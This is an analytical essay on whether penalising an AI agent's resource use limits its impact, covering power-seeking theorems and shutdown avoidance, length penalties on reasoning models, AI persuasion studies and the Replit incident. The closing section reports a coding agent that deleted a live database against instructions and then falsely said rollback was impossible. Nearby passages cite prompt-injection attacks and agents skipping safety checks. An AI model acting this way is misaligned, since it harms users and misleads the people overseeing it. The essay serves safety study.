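In their theorems, Turner and colleagues count goals instead of averaging over them. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a larger set that contains a relabelled copy of the first. For any reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours the larger set. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller one. Since "off" is a single state that the agent can never leave, optimal behaviour tends to avoid it.

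The proof requires an optimal agent in a finite, fully observable environment. It also requires an exact copy of the smaller set and no other way for the agent to reach the states in question. Resources do not appear in the theorems, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with a long horizon tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

An action that gains more power can be optimal for fewer goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. An average can rise because a few goals gain a lot. If one goal in three gains 0.6 and the other two lose 0.1 each, average attainable utility rises by about 0.13, even though most goals are worse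 off.

The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its example is a simplified Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is best in two and a fruit is best in four, because there are two fruits. A similar imbalance holds for an agent that doesn't maximize reward, as long as whenever its decision procedure picks death, swapping death's reward with a fruit's would make it pick a fruit instead. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable. If $n$ different swaps have this effect and never produce the same reward assignment, at least $n$ times as many reward assignments favour survival as favour death.

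Many procedures are retargetable, including one that tries actions partly at random and learns which gives the most reward. A procedure that always takes the same action is not, and neither is DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, when it plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go to the others. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power.

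### What happens when other things change

A coin that opens new states is a convenient fiction, and Sienicki and Sienicki set out exactly what it assumes. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent before it gains a resource and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it afterwards. If $\Pi_2$ contains everything in $\Pi_1$, then

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of plan $\pi$ and $\sup$ picks out the best attainable value. An added option can't lower that value, since the agent is free to ignore it. The two sides may be equal, as they are when an agent with no business on water acquires a canoe.

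This holds only if the environment, the goal and the agent's history stay fixed, and the old plans remain available at no extra cost. In practice, acquiring resources can break the conditions that concern the world, because it takes time, changes the environment and may lead other people to respond. Their response can make an extra option harmful. For example, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts. It may find it easier to make deals once it has given up the option of cheating.

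When the condition fails, the agent may gain less than it expected, but its impact isn't necessarily small. Suppose an agent takes its neighbour's fuel, and the neighbour responds by locking a gate that the agent often uses. If the fuel and the gate happen to be worth about the same for each auxiliary goal, the agent's attainable utilities barely change, and AUP measures almost no impact. The neighbour has still lost the fuel, and measuring how much fuel the agent acquired would detect this. In this case the crude proxy works better than AUP, the standard it is compared against, because AUP measures changes in the agent's own abilities and the harm was to the neighbour.

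### How much survives the critics?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by choosing an agent's desires at random and asking what it would be rational to do. According to *The Veto Variable*, he found only biases towards particular choices, with no guarantee that an agent would make them. One of these biases, Thorstad reports, is a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow doubts that taking power from people would help an agent do this, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A related criticism is that instrumental *divergence* is just as natural as convergence, because agents with different goals often need different means, as a climber needs rope and a canoeist needs a paddle. This criticism is a fair warning about which resource to meter, but it has less force for money and energy, which almost everyone can use.

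Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent's new range extends its old one in every direction, the agent will prefer its new position, provided it maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Money, energy and compute might extend an agent's range in this way, though he concedes it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every goal.

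He also proves that many situations can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 11/12 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. A fire extinguisher is useful for preventing a bad outcome, as in the first situation, while a prospector's drill is more like the second because it makes a good outcome more likely.

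No complete ranking of positions can predict which of two a random agent is at least as likely to choose, unless we know more about where its goals come from. A count of joules or dollars is a complete ranking, because it orders or ties any two situations. Whatever the unit, the count will therefore sometimes rank positions in a way that doesn't match what agents can do with them. AUP also assigns a number to every action, but it can do so only because the designer has already chosen the auxiliary goals. Tarsney thinks the comparison becomes more reliable when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because almost any goal would benefit from that, so very large acquisitions are the clearest case.

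Thorstad instead objects that the theorems depend on how we describe the world. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With enough of these states, Dreamland contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, offering Dreamland would be an easy way to retire dangerous agents. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat these states as much the same, but then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

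I think the second reply is right about agents, and it creates a problem for randomly generated auxiliary goals, under which every sheep would count as a separate opportunity. Measuring energy use in kilowatt-hours avoids this problem, because the total stays the same however finely we divide up the states.

There is still a gap between the theorems and trained systems. Thorstad points out that an agent pursues only the values it has, so a count over rearrangements of those values tells us little about any particular agent. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that training an agent with a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue that reward afterwards, as do Sienicki and Sienicki. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence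 in RLVR* (2026), which tests language models for convergent behaviour, concludes that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what the evidence has to show.

These are serious problems for a prediction that trained systems will seek resources. They weaken the correlation less, because it concerns what a resource makes possible. However, attainable utility assumes that the agent would make the best use of what it has, and a real agent may not. A robot vacuum cleaner that acquired a million dollars would not know how to use it, but the previous owner would still have lost a great deal.

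### When does resource use track impact?

Both arguments give us reason to expect that an agent which uses or acquires a lot of resources will change a lot. A designer who relies on a resource penalty also needs the converse to be true, that an agent which uses few resources will change little, and none of the theorems proves this. The correlation holds in both directions only if the resource meets three conditions.

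The resource has to be scarce. If a battery refills at once, using it deprives nobody of anything. Scarcity also connects the agent's gains to other people's losses, because one person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would all defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each person has absolute power over the pizza, and no one has less because the others have it too. Fuel is different because two people can't both burn the same litre.

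The resource also has to have many uses, so electricity is a better choice than canoe paddles. A unit of a resource with few uses matters a great deal to a few goals and not at all to the rest, so a fixed penalty per unit will be wrong for nearly all of them. Even for electricity, the penalty should depend on how much the agent already has, because extra options have diminishing value.

Finally, most large effects must require a lot of the resource. This condition supports the converse, and it depends more on the agent's surroundings than on the resource. In Mickey's workshop, every bucket takes energy to carry, so the broomstick can't flood the room without using a lot of energy, and a tight enough limit on energy also limits flooding. If the workshop had a tap, the broomstick could flood the room with very little energy by turning the handle once.

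## What useful work does a resource penalty discourage?

Mopping up a flooded workshop takes far more energy than turning on the tap that floods it, so an energy penalty discourages the mopping far more than the flooding. Plenty of other useful work also takes effort but disturbs little, such as searching for a proof, testing a program, or copying a file before changing it. How much of this work an agent gives up depends on how quickly its effort produces results.

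### How much effort does a penalty remove?

Suppose success is worth $V$, and $e$ units of effort produce it with probability $1-\exp(-ke)$. The number $k$ measures how easy the task is, because a higher $k$ means that each unit of effort removes a larger share of the remaining chance of failure. If each unit carries a penalty of $c$, the agent chooses $e$ to maximize

$$V\bigl(1-\exp(-ke)\bigr) - ce.$$

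It keeps working until the benefit of a little more effort, $kV\exp(-ke)$, falls to $c$. This happens at

$$e^* = \frac{\ln(kV/c)}{k},$$

as long as $kV$ exceeds $c$. Otherwise even the first unit isn't worth its penalty, and the agent does nothing.

With $V = k = 1$ and a penalty of 0.01, the agent puts in 4.6 units of effort and succeeds 99% of the time. Raising the penalty to 0.1 halves its effort to 2.3 units and lowers its success rate to 90%, so it fails ten times as often. The probability of failure at the optimum is $c/(kV)$, which rises in proportion to the penalty until the agent makes no effort at all.

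Hard tasks suffer most. With the penalty still at 0.1 and $V$ at 1, lowering $k$ gives:

| Ease of the task ($k$) | Units of effort | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The agent uses more resources as the task gets harder, until the task is so hard that the agent doesn't attempt it. At a penalty of 0.01, it would have used 23 units of resources on the hardest task and succeeded 90% of the time. The formula doesn't measure impact, so the penalty discourages a difficult proof as much as an equally difficult burglary.

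### Penalizing time and search

In 2019, Linda Linsefors proposed limiting an agent's effort by penalizing time. The agent maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T,$$

where $U(T)$ scores the world at time $T$, counted from when the agent starts, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of time. The agent chooses $T$ itself. Because $U$ is bounded, the agent never has a reason to continue past $(U_{\max}-U_{\min})/\lambda$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, that limit is 100 hours.

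Linsefors preferred this to a fixed deadline because the designer doesn't know in advance when extra time will stop helping. Physical time also seemed better than a count of computing operations, because it covers both planning and acting and keeps passing when the agent hands the work to another machine. The proposal doesn't specify what the agent does after $T$. Linsefors considered rewarding it for being switched off by then, but could define "off" only by relying on human judgment.

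A time penalty has some odd effects as a substitute for an impact measure. A thousand machines running for an hour incur the same penalty as one machine running for an hour. At a penalty of 0.01 per hour, an agent that waits a day for a person to approve its plan loses 0.24, although waiting uses almost no resources and has almost no impact.

Limiting time doesn't directly limit how hard the agent searches for the best plan within that time. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) considers penalizing the search itself. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is part of the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so its objective can penalize the resources its own thinking uses.

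Kinniment's example is a slot machine that sells tickets, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one. If the best ticket so far shows $x$, another improves on it by

$$\int_x^1 (y-x)\,dy = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2}$$

on average. The player should stop when this is no more than the price $c$ of a ticket, which means stopping at the first ticket above $1-\sqrt{2c}$. At a price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.8, and reaching it takes five tickets on average. At 0.005 it is 0.9, and reaching it takes ten. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy even one.

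An agent that is penalized for searching through plans will take the first one that is good enough. It resembles a satisficer, except that its objective determines what counts as good enough. A satisficer may be willing to become a maximizer, but Kinniment suggests that this agent might have no reason to change, because stopping early already maximizes its total score. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to work reliably in practice. One difficulty is that it is hard to measure the compute used to choose a plan separately from the compute used to carry it out, so the penalty also favours plans that take little computation to execute.

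Searching less is also different from having less impact. *Mild optimization* notes that even a limited search might find a plan that fills the galaxies with pink cars, while an agent that only minimizes its impact might go to extremes to remove every trace of it. A search penalty reduces impact if only a long search finds the harmful plans. But the robot probably considers the direct path through the vase first, and has to search further to find the way around.

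### What length penalties do to reasoning models

Recent experiments with reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, give some evidence about which work a penalty removes. Generating text takes compute, so developers train these models to write less, usually to save money. They measure accuracy rather than impact.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests the simplest penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. A correct answer earns 1, and each token subtracts 0.005. After 50 training steps, the average answer to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on the three other test sets.

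The model shortened its answers, as this reward encouraged. Its average score rose from $0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147$ to $0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209$, even though it got more problems wrong. A correct answer of 250 tokens would have scored −0.25, less than an immediate wrong guess.

Larger models can lose accuracy too. *Length Value Model* (2026) compares ways of shortening the output of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Training with a length penalty cut the average output by 15%, from 6,595 tokens to 5,599, and accuracy dropped from 60% to 51.25%. The paper's method, which steers the original model towards shorter output during generation, reached 54.17% accuracy with almost the same number of tokens. Some of the loss from training therefore came from the training method, not only from the shorter output.

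More selective penalties do much better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then places most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. Reasoning shrank by 64.3% on average, while accuracy rose by 5.7% relative to the original model. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalizes a list of tokens that typically mark overthinking. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, every penalty strength tested shortened reasoning by at least 12% on average and preserved performance, while penalizing random tokens had almost no effect.

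These models evidently produce a lot of waste, and penalizing it can save compute without reducing accuracy. *APR* (2026) criticizes uniform penalties because they can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones. But the stepwise method can make this distinction only because the training problems have known answers. A designer of a low-impact agent has no known answers to check side effects against. A step that checks whether a command might delete something important adds nothing to the model's score on a mathematics problem, so a penalty tuned for accuracy may remove it.

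### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

A long mathematical search on an isolated machine is nearly a pure case of work that uses many resources but has little impact. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the model works in a container, a closed-off software environment, with no network access.

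Of five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Its other 66 attempts ran to the spending limit without a verified proof. By resource use, those 66 attempts had the most impact, even though they changed almost nothing outside the container. The two successes cost less and settled questions that mathematicians cared about. Settling those questions was the task and not a side effect, but the results still show that spending can be a very poor guide to which attempts change the most.

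Suppose an agent had to pay for its own compute in this benchmark. Attempting 68 problems at $300 each and solving two corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.0001 per dollar. With $c = 1$, because each dollar spent counts as one dollar lost, the agent should attempt a problem only if a solution is worth more than $1/k$, or about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom give the same figure as the expected cost of a solution. An agent that knew only this average and valued a solution at $5,000 would attempt none of the 68 problems, including problem 74, which Astra solved in all six of its attempts, some of them outside the benchmark, for $47 to $271 each.

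A single value of $k$ doesn't fit the whole list. In those extra attempts, Astra solved three more problems, but it made 172 attempts on 56 others without solving any. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The first few hundred dollars bought much more than the rest. A penalty could sensibly stop the agent from repeating hopeless attempts, but the agent would need to recognize which ones were hopeless.

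A metering error in the benchmark run also shows what a strict limit can exclude. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. One over-budget attempt spent $405 and disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score, as their rules required, but a correct meter would have stopped the model before it found the disproof. The error also changed the measured use of resources by a factor of nearly two for the same behavior.

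Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month accounted for many of the 17. So the $300 limit had left some solvable problems unsolved, although the later successes could reflect better models as well as bigger budgets.

The impact in this example is low because of the container, not because mathematics or computing is inherently low-impact. If the agent used the same compute to guess passwords over a network, its resource use might look identical.

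### Checks, backups and repairs

Discouraging proof search has little effect on the world, but a resource penalty does more damage when it discourages work that prevents or repairs side effects. Suppose an agent has to update a customer database and can first make a backup, which takes 3 units of compute. The update has a 1% chance of corrupting the data. If the agent would then lose its task reward of 1 without a backup but keep it with one, the backup raises its expected reward by 0.01. The agent skips the backup whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.0033 per unit. The customers may lose far more than the agent does, but the agent's objective doesn't include their loss.

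A resource penalty also discourages repairs. AUP gives the agent that goes shopping no reason to close the front door and save the vase, while a resource penalty gives it a small reason to leave the door open, because closing it takes energy.

Some checks use so few resources that an agent would still run them under almost any penalty. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested software that inspects an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. Across 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of all errors with no false alarms. But a valid command can still delete the wrong folder, and recognizing that usually takes more work.

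An agent that pays for resources does have some reason to check its work, because mistakes waste resources too. Suppose each step goes wrong with a small probability $p$, a check costs as much as $v$ steps, and the agent discovers an error only at the next check, when it has to redo everything since the last one. If it checks every $n$ steps, the extra work per step is roughly

$$\frac{v}{n} + pn,$$

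which is smallest at $n = \sqrt{v/p}$. With $v = 4$ and $p = 0.01$, the agent should check every 20 steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version of this kind of rule for language-model agents. In their tests on GPT-6 Astra, it correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried.

The interval that minimizes the agent's own resource use may still be too long for everyone else. Suppose each step the agent takes between making an error and noticing it also harms other people, and that this harm is equivalent to the resources used in 6 steps of work. An error goes unnoticed for about $n/2$ steps on average, which adds $3pn$ to the total. The best interval is now $\sqrt{v/4p}$, or 10 steps, so an agent penalized only for its own resource use would check half as often as it should.

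### Do models behave worse when they think less?

If careful behaviour takes deliberation, penalizing compute might make an agent more dangerous. The best evidence for this comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attackers who controlled part of the input. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a website that also contained instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Giving the model more compute to reason with made attacks fail more often, and on tasks with an unambiguous right answer their success rate often fell towards zero. In one attack, called "think less", the attacker tries to make the model cut its reasoning short. A heavy compute penalty would also push the model to reason less.

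However, extra compute didn't reliably protect the model when the attacker wanted help with something harmful and the rules left room for interpretation. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits from extra compute in smaller open models, but more compute consistently made the models less robust when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning.

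Thinking seems to help less than we might expect with ordinary harmful requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared four open models with thinking switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts led to the same decision either way. Where thinking changed the decision, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three became more compliant overall and the fourth refused more. The final decision could be predicted from the model's internal state at its first thinking token with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that, without attacks, slow thinking tended to be less safe than fast thinking on four sets of test prompts. These results weaken the argument that cutting deliberation must make a model less safe.

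Training a model to think briefly could change its behaviour in ways that switching thinking off does not. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) compares several methods of shortening a model's reasoning. The most relevant is L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control length. With L1's two variants, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8% and 58.0% of 400 harmful requests, down from 68.8%. Its completion rate for harmful multi-step tasks rose from 55.5% to about 61.5%. Instructing the model to be concise reduced safe responses to 63.0%, but also reduced harmful task completion to 52.0%.

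Zeng and colleagues then trained models with a method that accounted for both safety and length. On Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses fell only to 65.0%, and on a related DeepSeek model it rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe. But the results from L1 suggest that a developer who penalizes length and tests only accuracy could miss a substantial loss of safety.

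All of this concerns what a model agrees to do, but side effects often come from an agent doing a legitimate task carelessly. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that an agent short of time or money may have to choose between failing the task and skipping a safety check. In a preliminary test, language models planned trips under explicit constraints such as a budget. They violated more constraints when the researchers extended the task beyond fifty steps or made the tools unreliable. This is relevant to resource penalties only by analogy, because the researchers made the work longer and harder without penalizing resource use. They also report that stronger reasoning made agents more likely to compromise, because the agents constructed justifications for breaking the rules.

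Additional compute seems most useful for running a separate check. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents often take risky actions even when they can identify the risk, and that more reasoning may not fix this. A separate verifier that criticized each proposed action made the agents much safer but required more compute, so a resource penalty would discourage an agent from calling one.

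Doing less can also be the safer choice. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested agents based on 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that telling them they could quit made them substantially safer. A resource penalty also encourages agents to quit, but it does so when a task needs many resources, even if the task is harmless, and it does little to discourage dangerous tasks that need few.

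### What exemptions and separate rates require

A designer could respond by exempting useful work from the penalty or penalizing it less. Researchers already vary length penalties in several ways. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates a problem's difficulty from how often the model solves it in repeated attempts, then penalizes tokens less on harder problems. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) adds a reflection penalty that depends on the problem's complexity, and *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty with the role of each chunk of reasoning.

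Adjusting the penalty for difficulty would fix the last row of the effort table. If $c$ is proportional to $k$, the ease of the task, then $kV/c$ stays the same, and so does the probability of success. The hardest task would have a penalty of 0.01 per unit instead of 0.1, and the agent would work on it for 23 units and succeed 90% of the time. But the adjustment would also lower the penalty for a difficult burglary, just as it would for a difficult proof.

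To favour the proof, the designer needs penalty rates that depend on impact. One reasonable approach is to set a low rate for compute in a sealed container and a high rate for changes to anything outside it. Suppose the penalty is 0.000001 per second of isolated compute and 0.05 per outside change. One outside change then adds the same penalty as almost 14 hours of isolated compute. The designer has to choose this ratio by judging how much each activity is likely to disturb, because no meter can supply it.

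The judgment is also coarse, since saving a draft in the user's own folder and emailing every customer both count as one outside change. The designer can keep splitting the category, but every new rate is another estimate of how much harm an activity does. With enough categories, the total is less a resource penalty than an impact measure built from a long list of human judgments, which the designer hoped to avoid by metering resources.

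Backups and tests are also hard to exempt, because the amount of storage or compute they use doesn't show which ones are safe. Copying customer records to a second server might be a backup or a leak. Running a program to test it might be harmless in a container but disastrous on a live database.

It may be better to have the surrounding software handle routine safeguards than to leave them to the agent. The software could back up the database before every update and inspect every command before it runs, using resources that don't count toward the agent's score. It could also stop counting time while the agent waits for a person's approval. The designer would still have to decide which actions need a safeguard, but could penalize the agent's own resource use without giving it a reason to skip safeguards.

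This doesn't help with a long search, where most of the effort is the task itself. In a sealed container, a fixed limit like Epoch AI's might work better than a penalty per unit. The agent may waste its whole allowance on an impossible problem, but it has no reason to abandon a difficult one to reduce its penalty.

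## Which cheap actions have large effects?

A resource penalty limits impact only where large effects require the agent itself to use a lot of resources. Often they don't, because most of the energy, money or labour comes from elsewhere. An agent can start a process that has its own supply of energy or money, release information that other people act on, destroy something that took a lot of work to build, or persuade people to do things themselves. A program that searches for proofs in a sealed container can spend hundreds of dollars without changing anything outside it, but if it had an email account, a few cents' worth of compute could change a great deal.

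### Opening gates and releasing secrets

Suppose an agent opens a dam gate with a 1-kilowatt motor that runs for six minutes, and 100,000 cubic metres of water fall 20 metres. The motor uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, while the falling water releases about 5,400. The agent's meter records only about one part in 54,000 of the energy, because rain supplied the rest. Similarly, approving a $2 million invoice takes about as much compute as approving a $20 one. A penalty on spending helps only if the designer counts the employer's money as the agent's.

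The designer could penalize the energy an action releases as well as the energy the agent draws. But this would require predicting how much water will flow and comparing it with what would have flowed anyway, which brings back the model and the baseline that metering the agent's own energy use avoids. The energy released would also be the same 5,400 kilowatt-hours whether the valley below is empty or full of houses.

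Releasing information can take even fewer resources, since copying a file takes almost none and everyone who receives it can make more copies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* but published only 24 example transcripts. The others often contain personal data, and somebody could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train more persuasive models. An agent with access to the files could probably upload them all in minutes without deleting any, but no amount of resources used later could make the transcripts secret again.

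### How persuasive are language models?

Persuasion is the best-studied of these low-resource actions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the listener. They worked by getting the model to supply more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. This is a problem for a compute penalty, because a larger model needs more compute for every word, while a better instruction adds almost none.

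Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated, so a designer can't assume that an agent's effect on opinions predicts its effect on actions.

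The comparison with expert humans consisted of four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the three that concerned attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured each persuader's effect against that group.

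The study gave the human experts a good chance. The selected laypeople were top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a first prize of £1,000. For a second attempt, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

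| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved agreement by about 13 points on average, and none of the 318 individual humans had a higher estimated effect. The models' lead seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims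 accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, though a correlation between 13 averages can't establish that the claims caused the effect.

A penalty on tokens would push a model towards shorter replies, which seems to limit its impact, but only weakly. The restricted models wrote less than a fifth as many words per reply but kept about 70% of their effect. Some of the lost 30% may have come from the delays, which a token penalty wouldn't impose.

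In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity competed against Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised 6.6p more per participant than a neutral conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3p more.

The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also online survey volunteers who didn't know their persuaders, and at most £1 was at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that humans might do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

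### Ten cents a conversation

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, six replies of 294 words come to about 2,350 tokens and cost 4.7 cents. Before each reply, the model also processes its instructions and the conversation so far. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and each of the listener's messages is 30 words, this adds about 12,700 input tokens, or 5.1 cents. The whole conversation therefore costs about 10 cents. Hidden reasoning would raise the figure, and reusing stored input would lower it.

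Spending those 10 cents moves the listener's agreement by an average of 13 points, of which perhaps two remain most of a year later. A donation conversation with five replies of the same length would cost about 8 cents and bring in an extra 21.3p, or 28 cents at $1.30 to the pound. The return would be larger if donations hadn't been limited to the bonus. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time, at the £140 an hour the researchers paid, cost about £23 and brought in 6.6p.

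A penalty on compute can't easily discourage these conversations without discouraging ordinary work much more. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with the same model costs 58 cents. A penalty low enough to permit that hour would also permit nearly six attempts to change somebody's mind.

Compute is a small part of the cost of persuasion when the persuader has to find an audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people to talk to a political chatbot. Each conversation took about $0.05 of compute, but advertising or payments to participants brought the total to between $2.39 and $3.68. If a conversation permanently persuades one listener in twenty, this comes to $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with their estimate of $100 for conventional video advertising.

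The comparison with advertising is fragile because it assumes that the chatbot works as well in a real campaign as in the experiment, but that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. With the median, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. The figures for reaching people are more informative, because they imply that a penalty on all spending would count about 50 times as much cost as a penalty on compute. But an assistant that already has millions of users doesn't need to pay for an audience.

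### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and after repeated instructions not to change anything. Tom's Hardware reported that the database had thousands of entries, and the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs said it covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

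At today's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, a deletion command of 50 tokens costs a tenth of a cent. Reading 20,000 tokens of code and conversation first would add 8 cents. For a rough estimate of the potential loss, suppose somebody had to rebuild the 2,402 records by hand at five minutes each. That would take 200 hours and cost about $6,000 at $30 an hour, over 70,000 times the cost of the agent's compute. Destroying work is often much cheaper than redoing it, because one command can erase the result of many hours.

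The actual loss was much smaller. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried anyway and recovered his data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin lost only some time because a copy of the database existed before the agent acted. Without that copy, he would have lost the whole database, but a compute meter would record about 8 cents in both cases.

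The false statement about the rollback was a dozen words long and cost about three hundredths of a cent, even less than the command. If Lemkin had believed it, it could have made the damage permanent.

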